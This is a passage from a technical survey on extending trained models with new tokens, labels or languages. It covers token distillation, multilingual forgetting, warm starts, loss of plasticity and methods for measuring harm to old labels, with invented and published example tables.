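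Liu and colleagues also trained one version twice to measure how much results vary between runs. Across nine comparisons, the differences in protein score, which runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.0067, so they treat differences below 0.013 as noise. They note that this probably understates the variation, because they repeated only one version, and only once. The estimate also applies only to the protein score, so it can't show whether a three-point fall in general accuracy is more than chance.

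The change in reasoning length is much clearer. All seven models wrote 43% to 50% less than the original, whichever code they used, so the cause is probably the training they had in common. Their loss on general text ended between 2.166 and 2.170, even though their accuracies differed by up to 3.7 points, so the loss did not show any difference in what they had kept.

The choice of code mattered far more for the new task, where protein scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.66. The highest-scoring code gives similar shapes similar tokens, each a string of 13 bits. Flipping one bit in 30% of the tokens lowered the score by only 0.019, while replacing those tokens at random lowered it by 0.347. A model that gets one bit of a token wrong therefore still produces nearly the right shape.

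### When new tokens change how old text is read

The guarantees so far apply only to text that is split into the same tokens as before, but a new token usually replaces several old ones. Hewitt's test sentence, "Aragorn told Frodo to mind Lothlorien", took 12 tokens in GPT-2, and six after the three names were added as tokens. The tokens for "told" and "to" also changed, so only "mind" kept its old one. GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and after the extension it used the versions without the space for "told" and "to".

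When this happens, the model no longer uses what it had learned about the sequence "F", "ro", "do". This is closer to drift, since the same text now produces different vectors, but it happens without any training. It isn't forgetting, because no old parameter has changed. It would also occur even if the new tokens could never be chosen as answers.

Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They took common words from a set of medical tests, turned them into tokens, and gave eight language models the same questions as before. They also asked the models to define the new tokens, and had a larger model judge the definitions. The table gives averages over the eight models.

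| Source of the new input vectors | Medical questions | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| No new tokens | 66.5% | 95.8% |
| Random, with the old vectors' average and spread | 57.5% | 0.1% |
| Average of the word's pieces | 60.8% | 18.6% |
| Next-token training of all input and output vectors | 59.8% | 33.3% |
| Next-token training of the new vectors only | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Token distillation | 64.6% | 74.4% |
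| Token distillation with some next-token training | 64.7% | 83.3% |

With random vectors from a noisy version of Hewitt's method, accuracy on the same questions fell by nine points, although every old weight was unchanged. A vector near the average of all the old ones is a safe output vector because it doesn't favour the new token, but it carries almost no meaning as an input vector.

The damage shows up much more in the definitions than in the medical questions. Averaging the pieces' vectors lowered the score on the questions by 5.7 points but reduced correct definitions from 96% to 19%. A model can often use the rest of a question to choose the right option without understanding one of its words, but it can't define that word.

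Training all the vectors gave worse results on the questions than not training them. Dobler and colleagues found that the training had damaged the old tokens' vectors. When they froze the old vectors and trained only the new ones on the same text, average accuracy rose by 3.2 points. The text was short passages chosen for containing new tokens, so many old tokens would rarely have appeared. Such rare tokens were also the main source of forgetting in Han and colleagues' experiments.

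### Distilling several tokens into one

A language model computes the meaning of "palatable" in its layers, as it processes the pieces "pal", "at" and "able" together. Adding the pieces' vectors doesn't give that meaning. Token distillation therefore looks for a single input vector that has the same effect as the pieces on how the model processes the rest of the text.

For each new token, the method takes up to 25 short passages that contain it. The unchanged model reads each passage twice, once with the word in pieces and once with the new token. Training then adjusts the new vector $e$ so that the hidden vectors at later positions match:

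$$\min_{e}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left\lVert H_{e}(s^{\text{new}})_i - H(s^{\text{old}})_j \right\rVert^2 \right].$$

Here $s^{\text{old}}$ and $s^{\text{new}}$ are the two versions of passage $s$, $H$ gives the hidden vectors, and $M$ pairs each later token's position in one version with its position in the other. The procedure changes only $e$ and takes less than ten minutes on one GPU for 2,500 new tokens.

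Distillation recovered most of the accuracy lost to the new tokens. On French questions, four models averaged 73.2% with the old tokens, 61.5% when each new token started from the average of its pieces, and 72.9% after distillation. Results were worse for tokens that stood for phrases, such as famous names or sayings like "spill the beans". For these, 65% of the definitions were correct, compared with 90% when the model read the phrase in pieces.

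Distillation trains only the input vector, so the output vector must be handled separately. Dobler and colleagues point out that the new token doesn't need an output vector, though without one the model can accept the token as input but not generate it. They also mention setting the output vector to zeros for compatibility with existing software, but in a model like GPT-2 small this would cause the failure Hewitt described.

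With tied weights, a token's input and output vectors are the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, which ties them, distillation produced a vector so long that it dominated the output scores. The model answered every request for a definition by writing that one token, so none of its definitions were correct. It still scored 56.2% on the medical questions, compared with 60.1% before the extension, so those scores didn't reveal that it could no longer write. Adding some next-token training limited the vector's length and raised the share of correct definitions to 79.5%.

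Training part of the model further can remove the remaining loss in performance from splitting text into the new tokens. Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral-7B, which reduced the number of tokens in Arabic test questions by 36%. They then trained the token vectors and the first and last layers.

| Source of the new input vectors | Arabic questions, before further training | Arabic questions, after further training |
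|---|---|---|
| No new tokens | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Average of the pieces | 36.2% | 45.4% |
| Token distillation | 44.2% | 47.5% |

The starting vector mattered much less after this training, and the gap between the two methods shrank from eight points to two. But the table covers only Arabic, and changing the layers could worsen the model's performance in other languages.

A team that has trained only the new vectors can protect old text more simply by splitting it into the same tokens as before. Those tokens and their vectors are unchanged, so the model processes the text exactly as it used to, and its predictions can change only because the new output vectors compete with the old ones. The team then needs a rule for deciding which texts get the new tokens.

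### Adding a language

Adding a language usually requires changing more of the model than its token vectors, and developers often no longer have the data that taught the model its old languages. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) tested how much the missing data matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which supports eight languages, on 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili, Urdu or Galician, with no text in the old languages. They added no tokens to the vocabulary, so any loss in the old languages comes from forgetting rather than from competition with new tokens.

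The table shows results for Swahili on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score 33%. The last row is the paper's own method, LayRA, which adds LoRA modules only to the first ten layers and the last two, and also trains the token vectors. It does not train the middle layers because earlier studies suggest that these work largely in English whatever the language of the text.

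| Training on Swahili | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 51.3% | 49.0% | 39.2% |
| All weights | 52.9% | 44.4% | 34.2% | 45.5% |
| LoRA in every layer | 55.9% | 48.8% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| LayRA | 54.2% | 47.4% | 46.8% | 45.3% |

Full training lowered the model's Hindi score almost to chance but its English score by only two points. English is the only old language that Pethkar and colleagues tested, and a test of English alone would have missed most of this damage. Limiting the training to LoRA modules prevented much of the loss and taught the model at least as much Swahili as full training did. LayRA protected Hindi slightly better than ordinary LoRA but was slightly worse on the other three languages. Its advantage was clearer when the new language was Urdu or Galician.

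Results depended on the new language's script as well as on whether the model already supported a related language. Urdu is closely related to Hindi, which Llama already supported, yet Llama learned Urdu poorly and forgot more in the process. Full training on Urdu lowered its Spanish score to 34.9%. Owodunni and Kumar attribute this to Llama's vocabulary, which breaks Urdu's script into many small pieces. Qwen2.5, which supports the similar Arabic script, kept more of its old languages when it learned Urdu than when it learned Swahili.

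Owodunni and Kumar avoided adding new tokens, though these would be an obvious remedy for Urdu. They cite earlier work that found more forgetting after vocabulary expansion. Extra tokens also change the number of weights, which makes it impossible to average the weights of models trained on different languages. They used such averaging to combine models trained on Galician and Swahili. On the sentence test, the combined model's average score over all languages was about as high as that of a model trained on both new languages together. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, its average score was 1.7 points lower.

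In *MultiHashFormer*, Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026) did include old-language data. They added 5,000 tokens each for Arabic, Chinese and Hindi to English models with a vocabulary of about 32,000, then trained on 6 billion tokens of the new languages and 2 billion of English. After the extension, the main version of their new design matched or beat standard models of similar size on nine of ten English tasks. But it was already better on most of those tasks before the extension, so the comparison doesn't show how much English either kind of model lost. Neither this study nor Owodunni and Kumar's ran the same extension with and without old-language data, so neither measured how much that data helps.

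The new design also removes the separation that makes embedding tuning safe. Instead of its own vector, each token has a combination of four code numbers. Each number selects one of 16,384 shared vectors from its own table, and the model blends the four into the token's input vector. A new token uses an unused combination, so the vocabulary can grow without new parameters. But if the code numbers are random, adding 15,000 tokens means that about 97% of the old tokens share at least one vector with a new token. Training the new tokens' vectors would then change the input vectors of those old tokens too.

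## Retraining on larger shares of data with more labels

Joint training keeps the old labels' examples in the training data. A common way to test it is to train models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a dataset, with more labels in each larger share, and plot accuracy on the labels from the first share. The larger shares usually also contain more examples of the old labels, which should raise accuracy on those labels. A flat curve may therefore mean that neither the extra labels nor the extra examples mattered, or that the extra examples made up for a loss caused by the extra labels.

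### Separating more data from more labels

An invented dataset has 40,000 photographs, 800 for each of 50 labels. Its first quarter contains only 20 of the labels, with 500 photographs each. The usual comparison trains one model on the first quarter and one on the whole dataset. A crossed design trains four models, one for each combination of label set (20 or 50 labels) and number of photographs per old label (500 or 800), and tests them all on the same photographs of the 20 old labels. The new labels, when included, have 800 photographs each. These accuracies are also invented.

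| Photographs per old label | Trained on the 20 old labels | Trained on all 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 71% |
| 800 | 86% | 80% |

The usual comparison, between the top-left and bottom-right models, shows no change in accuracy. The other two models show that the extra photographs alone would have raised accuracy to 86%, and that the new labels then lowered it by six points. With only 500 photographs per old label, the new labels would have lowered accuracy by nine points. The harm from new labels therefore depends on how well the model has learned the old ones.

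A team that can train only one extra model should train it on all the old labels' data, without the new labels. In this example, that model shows that the old labels could have reached 86%.

### The same ten birds among a thousand

Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, report enough results to fill in such a table with real numbers. They took an image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on photographs from eBird, a database that birdwatchers contribute to. Each smaller dataset was contained in the larger ones, and each species kept the same test photographs throughout. The table shows accuracy on ten species that appear in every dataset. The last column uses restricted scoring.

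| Photographs per species | Trained on the ten species | Trained on 1,000 species | Trained on 1,000, only the ten allowed as answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.6% | 24.7% | 66.6% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 55.7% | 85.6% |

Accuracy on the original ten species barely changed, from 55.6% to 55.7%, when the training data grew from those ten species with 10 photographs each to 1,000 species with 100 each. Increasing the photographs without adding species would have raised accuracy to 74.0%, so the 990 new species lowered it by about 18 points.

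The last column shows that training on the new species made the network about 11 points better at telling the original ten apart, whether it had 10 or 100 photographs of each. Including the new species as possible answers then lowered accuracy on the original ten by 42 points with 10 photographs and 30 points with 100. Adding labels can therefore improve a semantic space and still lower accuracy on the old labels.

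With 300 test photographs, each accuracy has a standard error of up to about three points, so chance can't explain the 18-point loss. The size of the loss depends on which species count as old. When Van Horn and Perona's 100-species dataset grew to 1,000 species, with 100 photographs of each, accuracy on the original 100 species fell only from 70.2% to 65.2%.

Van Horn and Perona conclude that adding classes reduces accuracy only minimally if there is enough data. They compare each network's average accuracy over all the species it was trained to recognize, which was 74.0% for ten species and 71.5% for 1,000. But accuracy on the original ten species fell to 55.7%, and the overall average stayed high because the 990 new species averaged 71.6%.

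Accuracy on the old labels also depends on the amount of data for the new ones. When the original ten species had 100 photographs each and the others had 10, accuracy on the ten was 61.3%. It fell to 55.7% when the others also had 100 each.

Old labels are at a greater disadvantage if they stay rare while other labels gain data. In another test, 900 species kept 10 photographs each while the other 100 went from 10 to 1,000. Accuracy on the rare species rose from 35.0% to 50.9% when only those 900 were allowed as answers, but only from 34.0% to 38.6% when all 1,000 were allowed. The extra photographs improved the space for the rare species too, but the network now misclassified many photographs of them as common species.

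### What to hold constant as the dataset grows

Nested shares keep the old examples the same from one model to the next, so differences between models don't come from swapping those examples for better ones. How the shares are drawn also determines which labels count as new. If each share is a random sample of the whole dataset, a label with $n$ examples has a probability of about $0.75^n$ of being missing from the first quarter, which is 24% for five examples and practically zero for 100. The old labels are then mostly common and the new ones mostly rare, so the experiment provides little evidence about adding common labels.

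The amount of training is harder to hold constant. Suppose a model trains on the invented dataset in batches of 100 photographs, and the first quarter gets 2,000 steps, or 20 passes over its data. The old labels make up all of each batch at first, but only 40% of a batch from the full dataset. There are at least three ways to choose the number of steps for the full dataset.

| | First quarter | Full dataset, same steps | Full dataset, same passes | Full dataset, same old-label training |
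|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Old-label photographs per batch | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Passes over each photograph | 20 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Old-label photographs processed, with repeats | 200,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 | 200,000 |

Accuracy on the old labels may fall if the number of steps stays the same, because the model trains on them less, or rise if the number of passes stays the same, because it trains on them more. The last column keeps the amount of training on the old labels constant, but the model still takes more steps in total. Van Horn and Perona instead trained each network until its error on separate validation photographs rose steadily, then kept the most accurate version. This makes undertraining less likely, but the amount of training differs between networks.

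Another possible remedy is to give every label an equal share of each batch, however many examples it has. Van Horn and Perona tried this with 1,000 photographs of each common species and 10 of each rare one. With ten common species, the rare ones scored 34.2% when batches followed the proportions of the dataset, but only 32.1% with equal shares. With 100 common species, their score fell from 38.6% to 33.5%. Equal shares mean repeating the same ten photographs of each rare species many times, which probably encourages the network to memorise them.

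### Starting afresh or continuing from the previous model

Each time the share of data grows, training can start over from random weights or continue from the previous model, which is called a warm start. A warm start should save time, since the previous model has already been trained on much of the data. But it can lower accuracy even when no labels are added.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, compared image networks trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it with networks trained on all of it from the start. The label set stayed the same. An 18-layer network trained on half the data first (a "warm start") reached 74.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.0% and 41.4% without the warm start. Both kinds of network fitted their training data equally well, and differed only on new images. The gap was larger when the first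 round used a smaller share of the data, and when data arrived in many small batches. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) likewise reports that the size of the first share affected test accuracy but hardly affected training accuracy.

Some training settings closed the gap, but then the warm start no longer saved time. Ash and Adams found that a simple change to the starting weights worked better. Before each new round, their method shrinks every weight $\theta$ and adds a little random noise:

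$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{previous}} + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1 .$$

A warm-started network already fits the old photographs, so they produce much smaller gradients than the new ones do. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, which makes the gradients more equal in size. For example, if the right label for an old photograph outscores the only other label by 10 in a simple three-layer network without bias terms, the gradient of the loss with respect to the right label's score has a magnitude of only 0.00005. Multiplying the weights by $\lambda = 0.6$ reduces the lead to $0.6^3 \times 10 = 2.16$ and increases that magnitude to 0.10. Apart from the effect of the noise, the network still gives the same answers, but the old photographs influence its training again.

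Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, ran a warm-start experiment in which they added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept all the old data. At each stage, they compared the continuing network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was more accurate at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. More and more of its units had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues call this decline in the ability to learn "loss of plasticity" and distinguish it from forgetting what the network already knew. Shrinking and perturbing the weights reduced the loss of plasticity, and continually resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units removed it.

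Both networks had the same labels and data at each stage, so competition can't explain the gap between them. But the scores cover all the classes together, so they don't show how much of the loss came from the oldest ones. Training from scratch on every share is a safer way to measure the effect of new labels. A team that plans to use warm starts should test those as well.

Language models seem to tolerate continued training for longer. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) introduced languages in stages to models with 3 billion parameters, keeping the earlier languages in the mix. One model, for example, spent the first quarter of its training on English alone and the rest on all the languages. Each addition temporarily raised the loss on the earlier languages. The non-English languages ended with about the same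 loss as in models trained on every language from the start. English ended with a lower loss in the models that began with it, but those models had also trained on more English.

Loss of plasticity does appear in language models after very long training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each language per turn. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Larger models at first learned it faster after more cycles, but every model eventually became slower. For a model with $P$ parameters, not counting token vectors, the slowdown began after about

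$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83}$$

turns. Doubling a model's size therefore delays it by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating to a billion parameters gives 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The three models that they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages slowed down too, so sudden changes of language aren't the only cause. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the problem is smaller when data change gradually. These experiments measure the learning of new material, so they bear on how many times a team can extend the same model, but not on how well it keeps its old labels.

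### More labels or more examples of each

A dataset of fixed size can have many labels with few examples each, or few labels with many examples each. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, tested which gives the more useful space. They trained encoders on parts of ImageNet with 1,000 to 100,000 photographs and 2 to 1,000 labels. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear readout for each of six other image collections. For a given number of photographs, an intermediate number of labels worked best.

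Their theory gives a rule for finding it. With $K$ classes and $n$ photographs per class, the part of their error bound that depends on the division has the form

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

If the total $N = Kn$ is fixed, this is smallest when $K = (a/b)\sqrt{N}$ and $n = (b/a)\sqrt{N}$. The best number of classes and the best number of photographs per class both grow with the square root of the dataset's size. For example, if 10,000 photographs worked best as 100 classes of 100, 40,000 would work best as 200 classes of 200. But Zhang and colleagues measured how well the space served other tasks and didn't test accuracy on the original classes, which could also be confused with more classes as $K$ grew.

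*All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (2025) also reports that spaces trained on fewer classes are less accurate on unseen classes, with all 12 loss functions tested. But removing classes also removes their photographs, so the lower accuracy may be due to having fewer photographs rather than fewer classes.

A cleaner test keeps the images the same and only adds labels to them. *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020) did this with 100 street scenes in which a model had to mark every person. Labelling a few other kinds of object as well made the model worse at finding people, but labelling enough of them made it better. Because the data for the old label stayed fixed, this change can't come from extra examples, as it could in the usual data-share experiment. The effect of adding a few labels also doesn't reliably predict the effect of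 adding many.

### Languages that share a model

The largest experiments on joint training with a growing set of things to learn come from multilingual language models. Adding a language, unlike adding a label, needn't change the number of competing tokens, because these models generally use one vocabulary for all their languages. If that number stays fixed, a change in an old language's loss comes mainly from how the languages share the model's parameters and training.

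Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula for the loss on one language when a model with $N$ parameters trains on $K$ languages, with $D$ tokens of each:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}} .$$

The middle term, the loss from having too few parameters, grows as languages are added. The last term, the loss from having too little text, shrinks because training on one language also helps the model with others. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the middle term by 16% and lowers the last by 5%, so adding languages reduces the total loss only if the last term is more than about three times the middle one.

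Training on more text shrinks the last term, so an early benefit should later turn into a penalty. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained models on nested sets of 12 and 200 languages, then compared the models on the shared 12 after equal amounts of text in each of those languages. In their largest models, the 200-language version was better on the 12 at first and worse later.

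Averaged over four model sizes, the penalty was 0.080, which means the typical probability of the correct token was about 8% lower. It fell to 0.014 in models with 32 experts, which are alternative blocks of weights. Each token passes through only one expert per layer, so the model can store much more with little extra computation per token. Dag and colleagues matched the text in each old language, so the penalty didn't come from having less old data. But the 200-language models trained on more text overall, so the comparison measures the combined effect of more languages and more training on them.

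According to Longpre and colleagues' formula, quadrupling the number of languages without raising the loss requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The formula assumes that all languages get equal amounts of text, and it doesn't account for the effect of repeating text when a language has too little.

Foroutan and colleagues found that adding more languages to the training data barely raised a model's loss on English. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion of English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with 25 of them and with 400. It rose from 2.675 to 2.707 under temperature sampling, which gives rare languages a larger share. With the sampling temperature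 they used, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about eight times as much training.

Because the total amount of text was fixed, each added language left less for the others. Under temperature sampling, more of the reduction came from languages such as German and French, which help the model learn English. The rise in English loss may therefore reflect which languages had their text reduced as much as the number of languages. In another version, each group of languages kept the same amount of text when the next group was added. Loss on the existing groups then stayed stable with natural proportions and rose less than before with temperature sampling, so some of the earlier harm came from having less data.

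These results don't necessarily conflict with the penalty that Dag and colleagues measured. Their models used at most 0.6 billion parameters per token, and in the formula the penalty from sharing shrinks as models get larger.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, measured how experimental design affects whether adding languages makes an embedding space worse. They trained small text encoders on up to 100 languages in eight designs. The total amount of text was either fixed or growing, it was divided among languages either equally or in realistic proportions, and scores were averaged over either all languages or the first ten. They checked whether each text had the same neighbours as in a strong English space, and whether translations of the same text lay close together. The space got worse on every measure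 in four designs, and stayed stable or improved on at least one measure in the other four.

Most designs without a general decline left the languages being scored with plenty of text. In one, the first ten languages kept all their text as others were added, and their scores stayed roughly stable. When the total amount of text is fixed, adding languages leaves less for the old ones, so a decline may come from having less data. Bafna and colleagues added languages with less and less available text, so the average score over all the languages could fall even if the scores of the first ten did not.

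They also prove that keeping languages distinct while preserving the relations between meanings requires a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, as with single labels. Thirty extra dimensions could be enough for 7,000 languages.

Even when a study measures only the old languages, their average can hide declines in some of them. Dag and colleagues expanded a model with 32 experts from 50 languages to 200. Training on as much text in each original language as before took 1.75 times the original computation, and restoring the average loss across those languages took 1.92 times. At that point, 32 of the 50 were worse than before. A version that harmed none of them took 2.32 times the original computation, though a smaller budget might have been enough.

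## How to test that old labels are unharmed

An extension can leave the average unchanged and still make some old labels worse. Whether that counts as harm depends on what the team set out to preserve, so it has to decide this before seeing any results. A full test takes these steps:

1. Set aside test items for the old labels, and choose the largest loss that would be acceptable. This is the non-inferiority margin.
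2. Record the old model's answer to every item, extend the model, and record the new model's answers to the same items.
3. Score the new model twice, once with all labels allowed and once with only the old ones (restricted scoring).
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the competition loss expected from adding the labels to an unchanged model.
5. Freeze the new encoder, refit the readout and score the items again.
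6. Train a model jointly on the data of all the labels and score it on the same items.
7. Repeat the extension with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training.

### Choosing the test items

The test items must stay out of all later training data. If someone re-splits a dataset after it grows, some of the old test photographs will end up in the training set. Suppose accuracy on unseen photographs falls from 80% to 79%, but a tenth of the test photographs have leaked into training and the new model gets all of those right. The measured accuracy is then 81.1%, so the loss looks like a gain. Near-copies of test items in the training data, such as neighbouring frames of a video, can have the same effect. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) includes a streaming test in which old test sets become new training sets, and for that test it reports accuracy only on data the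 model has not yet trained on.

Test items can also depend on one another. Ten photographs of the same dog provide less evidence than one photograph each of ten dogs, because a model that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that treating such items as independent can make confidence intervals wrong by more than a factor of ten. If 2,000 photographs show 200 dogs, ten of each, and changes in the model's results have a correlation of 0.3 between photographs of the same dog, the test is only as precise as one with 540 independent photographs. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test for two models scored on the same clustered items.

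### What each score points to

In this invented example, a model with 100 old labels has learned 50 new ones by sequential training, with a few stored examples of the old labels. All scores are for test items with old labels.

| Model | Labels allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old | 90% |
| Old model with new labels added, nothing else changed | All | 86% |
| New model | All | 76% |
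| New model | Old | 87% |
| New encoder, readout refitted on old labels | Old | 89% |
| New encoder, readout refitted on equal numbers of examples of every label | All | 84% |
| Jointly trained model | All | 85% |

The fall from 90% to 86% is the competition loss. To measure it, the team encodes examples of the new labels with the old encoder and adds each label's mean as a prototype. If the team doesn't yet know the new labels, it can forecast the loss with the competition formula. The new model has lost 14 points in total, so about ten must come from changes to its parameters.

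Accuracy falls from 90% to 87% when only old labels are allowed. New labels can't compete in this restricted scoring, so the drop is forgetting. The new model's accuracy is another 11 points lower when new labels are also allowed. On those items, the right label still scores highest among the old labels, but a new label scores higher. Competition explains about four of these points, and the rest suggest a bias toward new labels.

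Restricted scoring should allow all the old labels at once. If labels arrived in several rounds, allowing only those from the item's own round makes the test too easy. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that if a round had only one label, the model could only choose the right answer.

Refitting the readout shows how much of the lost accuracy comes from a misplaced readout and how much from information that the encoder has lost. With only old labels allowed, refitting recovers two of the three lost points, so the encoder accounts for about one. This assumes that a refitted readout on the old encoder would also have scored 90%. With all labels allowed, refitting raises accuracy from 76% to 84%, so most of the damage was in the readout. Joint training scores one point higher, which may be because the sequentially trained encoder never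 learned to separate some old labels from new ones. If joint training had also scored 76%, the team could not have blamed sequential training for the fall. These losses don't add up exactly, because one item can be lost for two reasons.

A refitted score needs a baseline from an encoder that never trained on the old labels. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) measured this baseline for one CIFAR-10 class. The refitted readout recognised the class 98.2% of the time on an encoder that had trained on it and 45.1% of the time on one that had not. A refitted score of 45% would therefore be no evidence that the encoder had kept anything about that class. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) followed one group of CIFAR-100 labels through sequential training and found that refitted accuracy on them quickly dropped to its level from before the network had learned them.

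A team that retrains on a larger dataset also needs a comparison model, trained on all the old labels' data but without the new labels. Comparing the two models, as in the crossed design, shows whether extra examples of the old labels are hiding a loss. To test whether a smaller share of training lowered the old labels' accuracy, the team can give them as many training steps as they had before. If their accuracy recovers, the smaller share was the cause.

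### Measures for a series of extensions

Researchers who add labels in several rounds usually record an accuracy matrix. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines its entry $R_{i,j}$ as the accuracy on group $j$ after training on group $i$. Here is an invented matrix for three groups.

| After training on | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
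| Group 1 | 84% | – | – |
| Group 2 | 90% | 88% | – |
| Group 3 | 78% | 80% | 86% |

For $T$ groups, the average final accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 81.3%. Backward transfer compares each earlier group's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right).$$

The standard forgetting measure, from Chaudhry and colleagues, uses each group's best earlier accuracy instead:

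$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right).$$

In the example, backward transfer is −7 points and forgetting is 10 points. They differ because group 1 improved to 90% before it declined, and backward transfer doesn't count that improvement. But forgetting is measured from the best earlier result, which is partly due to luck. If a group's true accuracy never changes and each of ten earlier results varies independently by about a point, the best will be 1.5 points too high on average, and forgetting will be overstated by that amount. The measure also counts competition loss as forgetting when all the labels learned so far are allowed as answers.

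Papers define backward transfer differently. *The CLEAR Benchmark* uses the term for the plain average of the entries below the diagonal, which is 82.7% here rather than −7 points.

A low forgetting score may also mean that the model learned less. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, taught networks handwritten digits two at a time. Distillation ended with 80.3% average accuracy and 23.9 points of forgetting, while their own method ended with 77.9% and 11.3 points. These figures imply that the distilled network averaged about 99% on each pair just after learning it, and the other network only about 87%, so much of the difference in forgetting came from the second network's lower initial accuracy. To detect this, Chaudhry and colleagues also measure "intransigence", the amount by which a model's accuracy on the newest group falls short of a jointly trained model's.

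All these measures are averages, and the more labels there are, the less each label affects them. With 100 old labels, accuracy on one could fall from 90% to zero and lower the average by only 0.9 points. Averaging over old and new labels together hides even more. *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2024) notes that when a model starts with many labels and gains a few at a time, the original labels dominate the average. If a model with 60 labels gains five more, accuracy on those five could fall from 80% to 20% and lower the overall average by less than five points. A drop on the old labels is just as easy to miss when the new ones outnumber them.

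### Counting the answers that turn wrong

Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting item by item, as the share of all items that the model got right before the later training and wrong afterwards. They count items that went from wrong to right as gains.

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice, so some of these changes come from guessing. A model that guesses among $k$ options gets $k-1$ answers wrong for each one it gets right by luck. If its accuracy is $a$, about $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of its answers must be lucky. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting that would arise by chance as

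$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\left(1 - a_{\text{after}}\right)$$

and subtract it from the measured forgetting. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% with no gains, so that 10% of the items turn wrong. The model had 20% wrong answers before, which implies 6.7% lucky ones, and 30% of those is 2%. The corrected forgetting is therefore 8 points. The paper prints "about 6%" for this case, which doesn't follow from its formula.

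The correction is only rough. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of its guesses right, so it scores 70%. If it takes the test again and guesses afresh, three quarters of its lucky answers become wrong, which is 7.5% of all items. The formula subtracts only 3 points, because it uses the error rate on all items instead of the higher rate on guessed ones. The unchanged model would therefore appear to have forgotten 4.5% of the items. If a model tends to repeat its guesses, the formula subtracts too much. Running the unchanged model twice gives a better baseline.

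They made almost 30 comparisons using 12 public tests, which covered subjects from maths to common sense. The table shows some of their results, corrected for chance.

| Later training | Starting model | Items forgotten | Items gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
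| Large-scale reasoning training (QwQ) | Qwen2.5 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset (LIMO) | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Maths training (OpenMath2) | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, barely changed Llama's average score, although about a tenth of the items went from right to wrong. In maths, Llama gained 19.3% of the items and forgot 7.3%, but in the "culture" category it gained 3.9% and forgot 25.3%. That category contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general. Larger models usually forgot less. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training did not reliably help.

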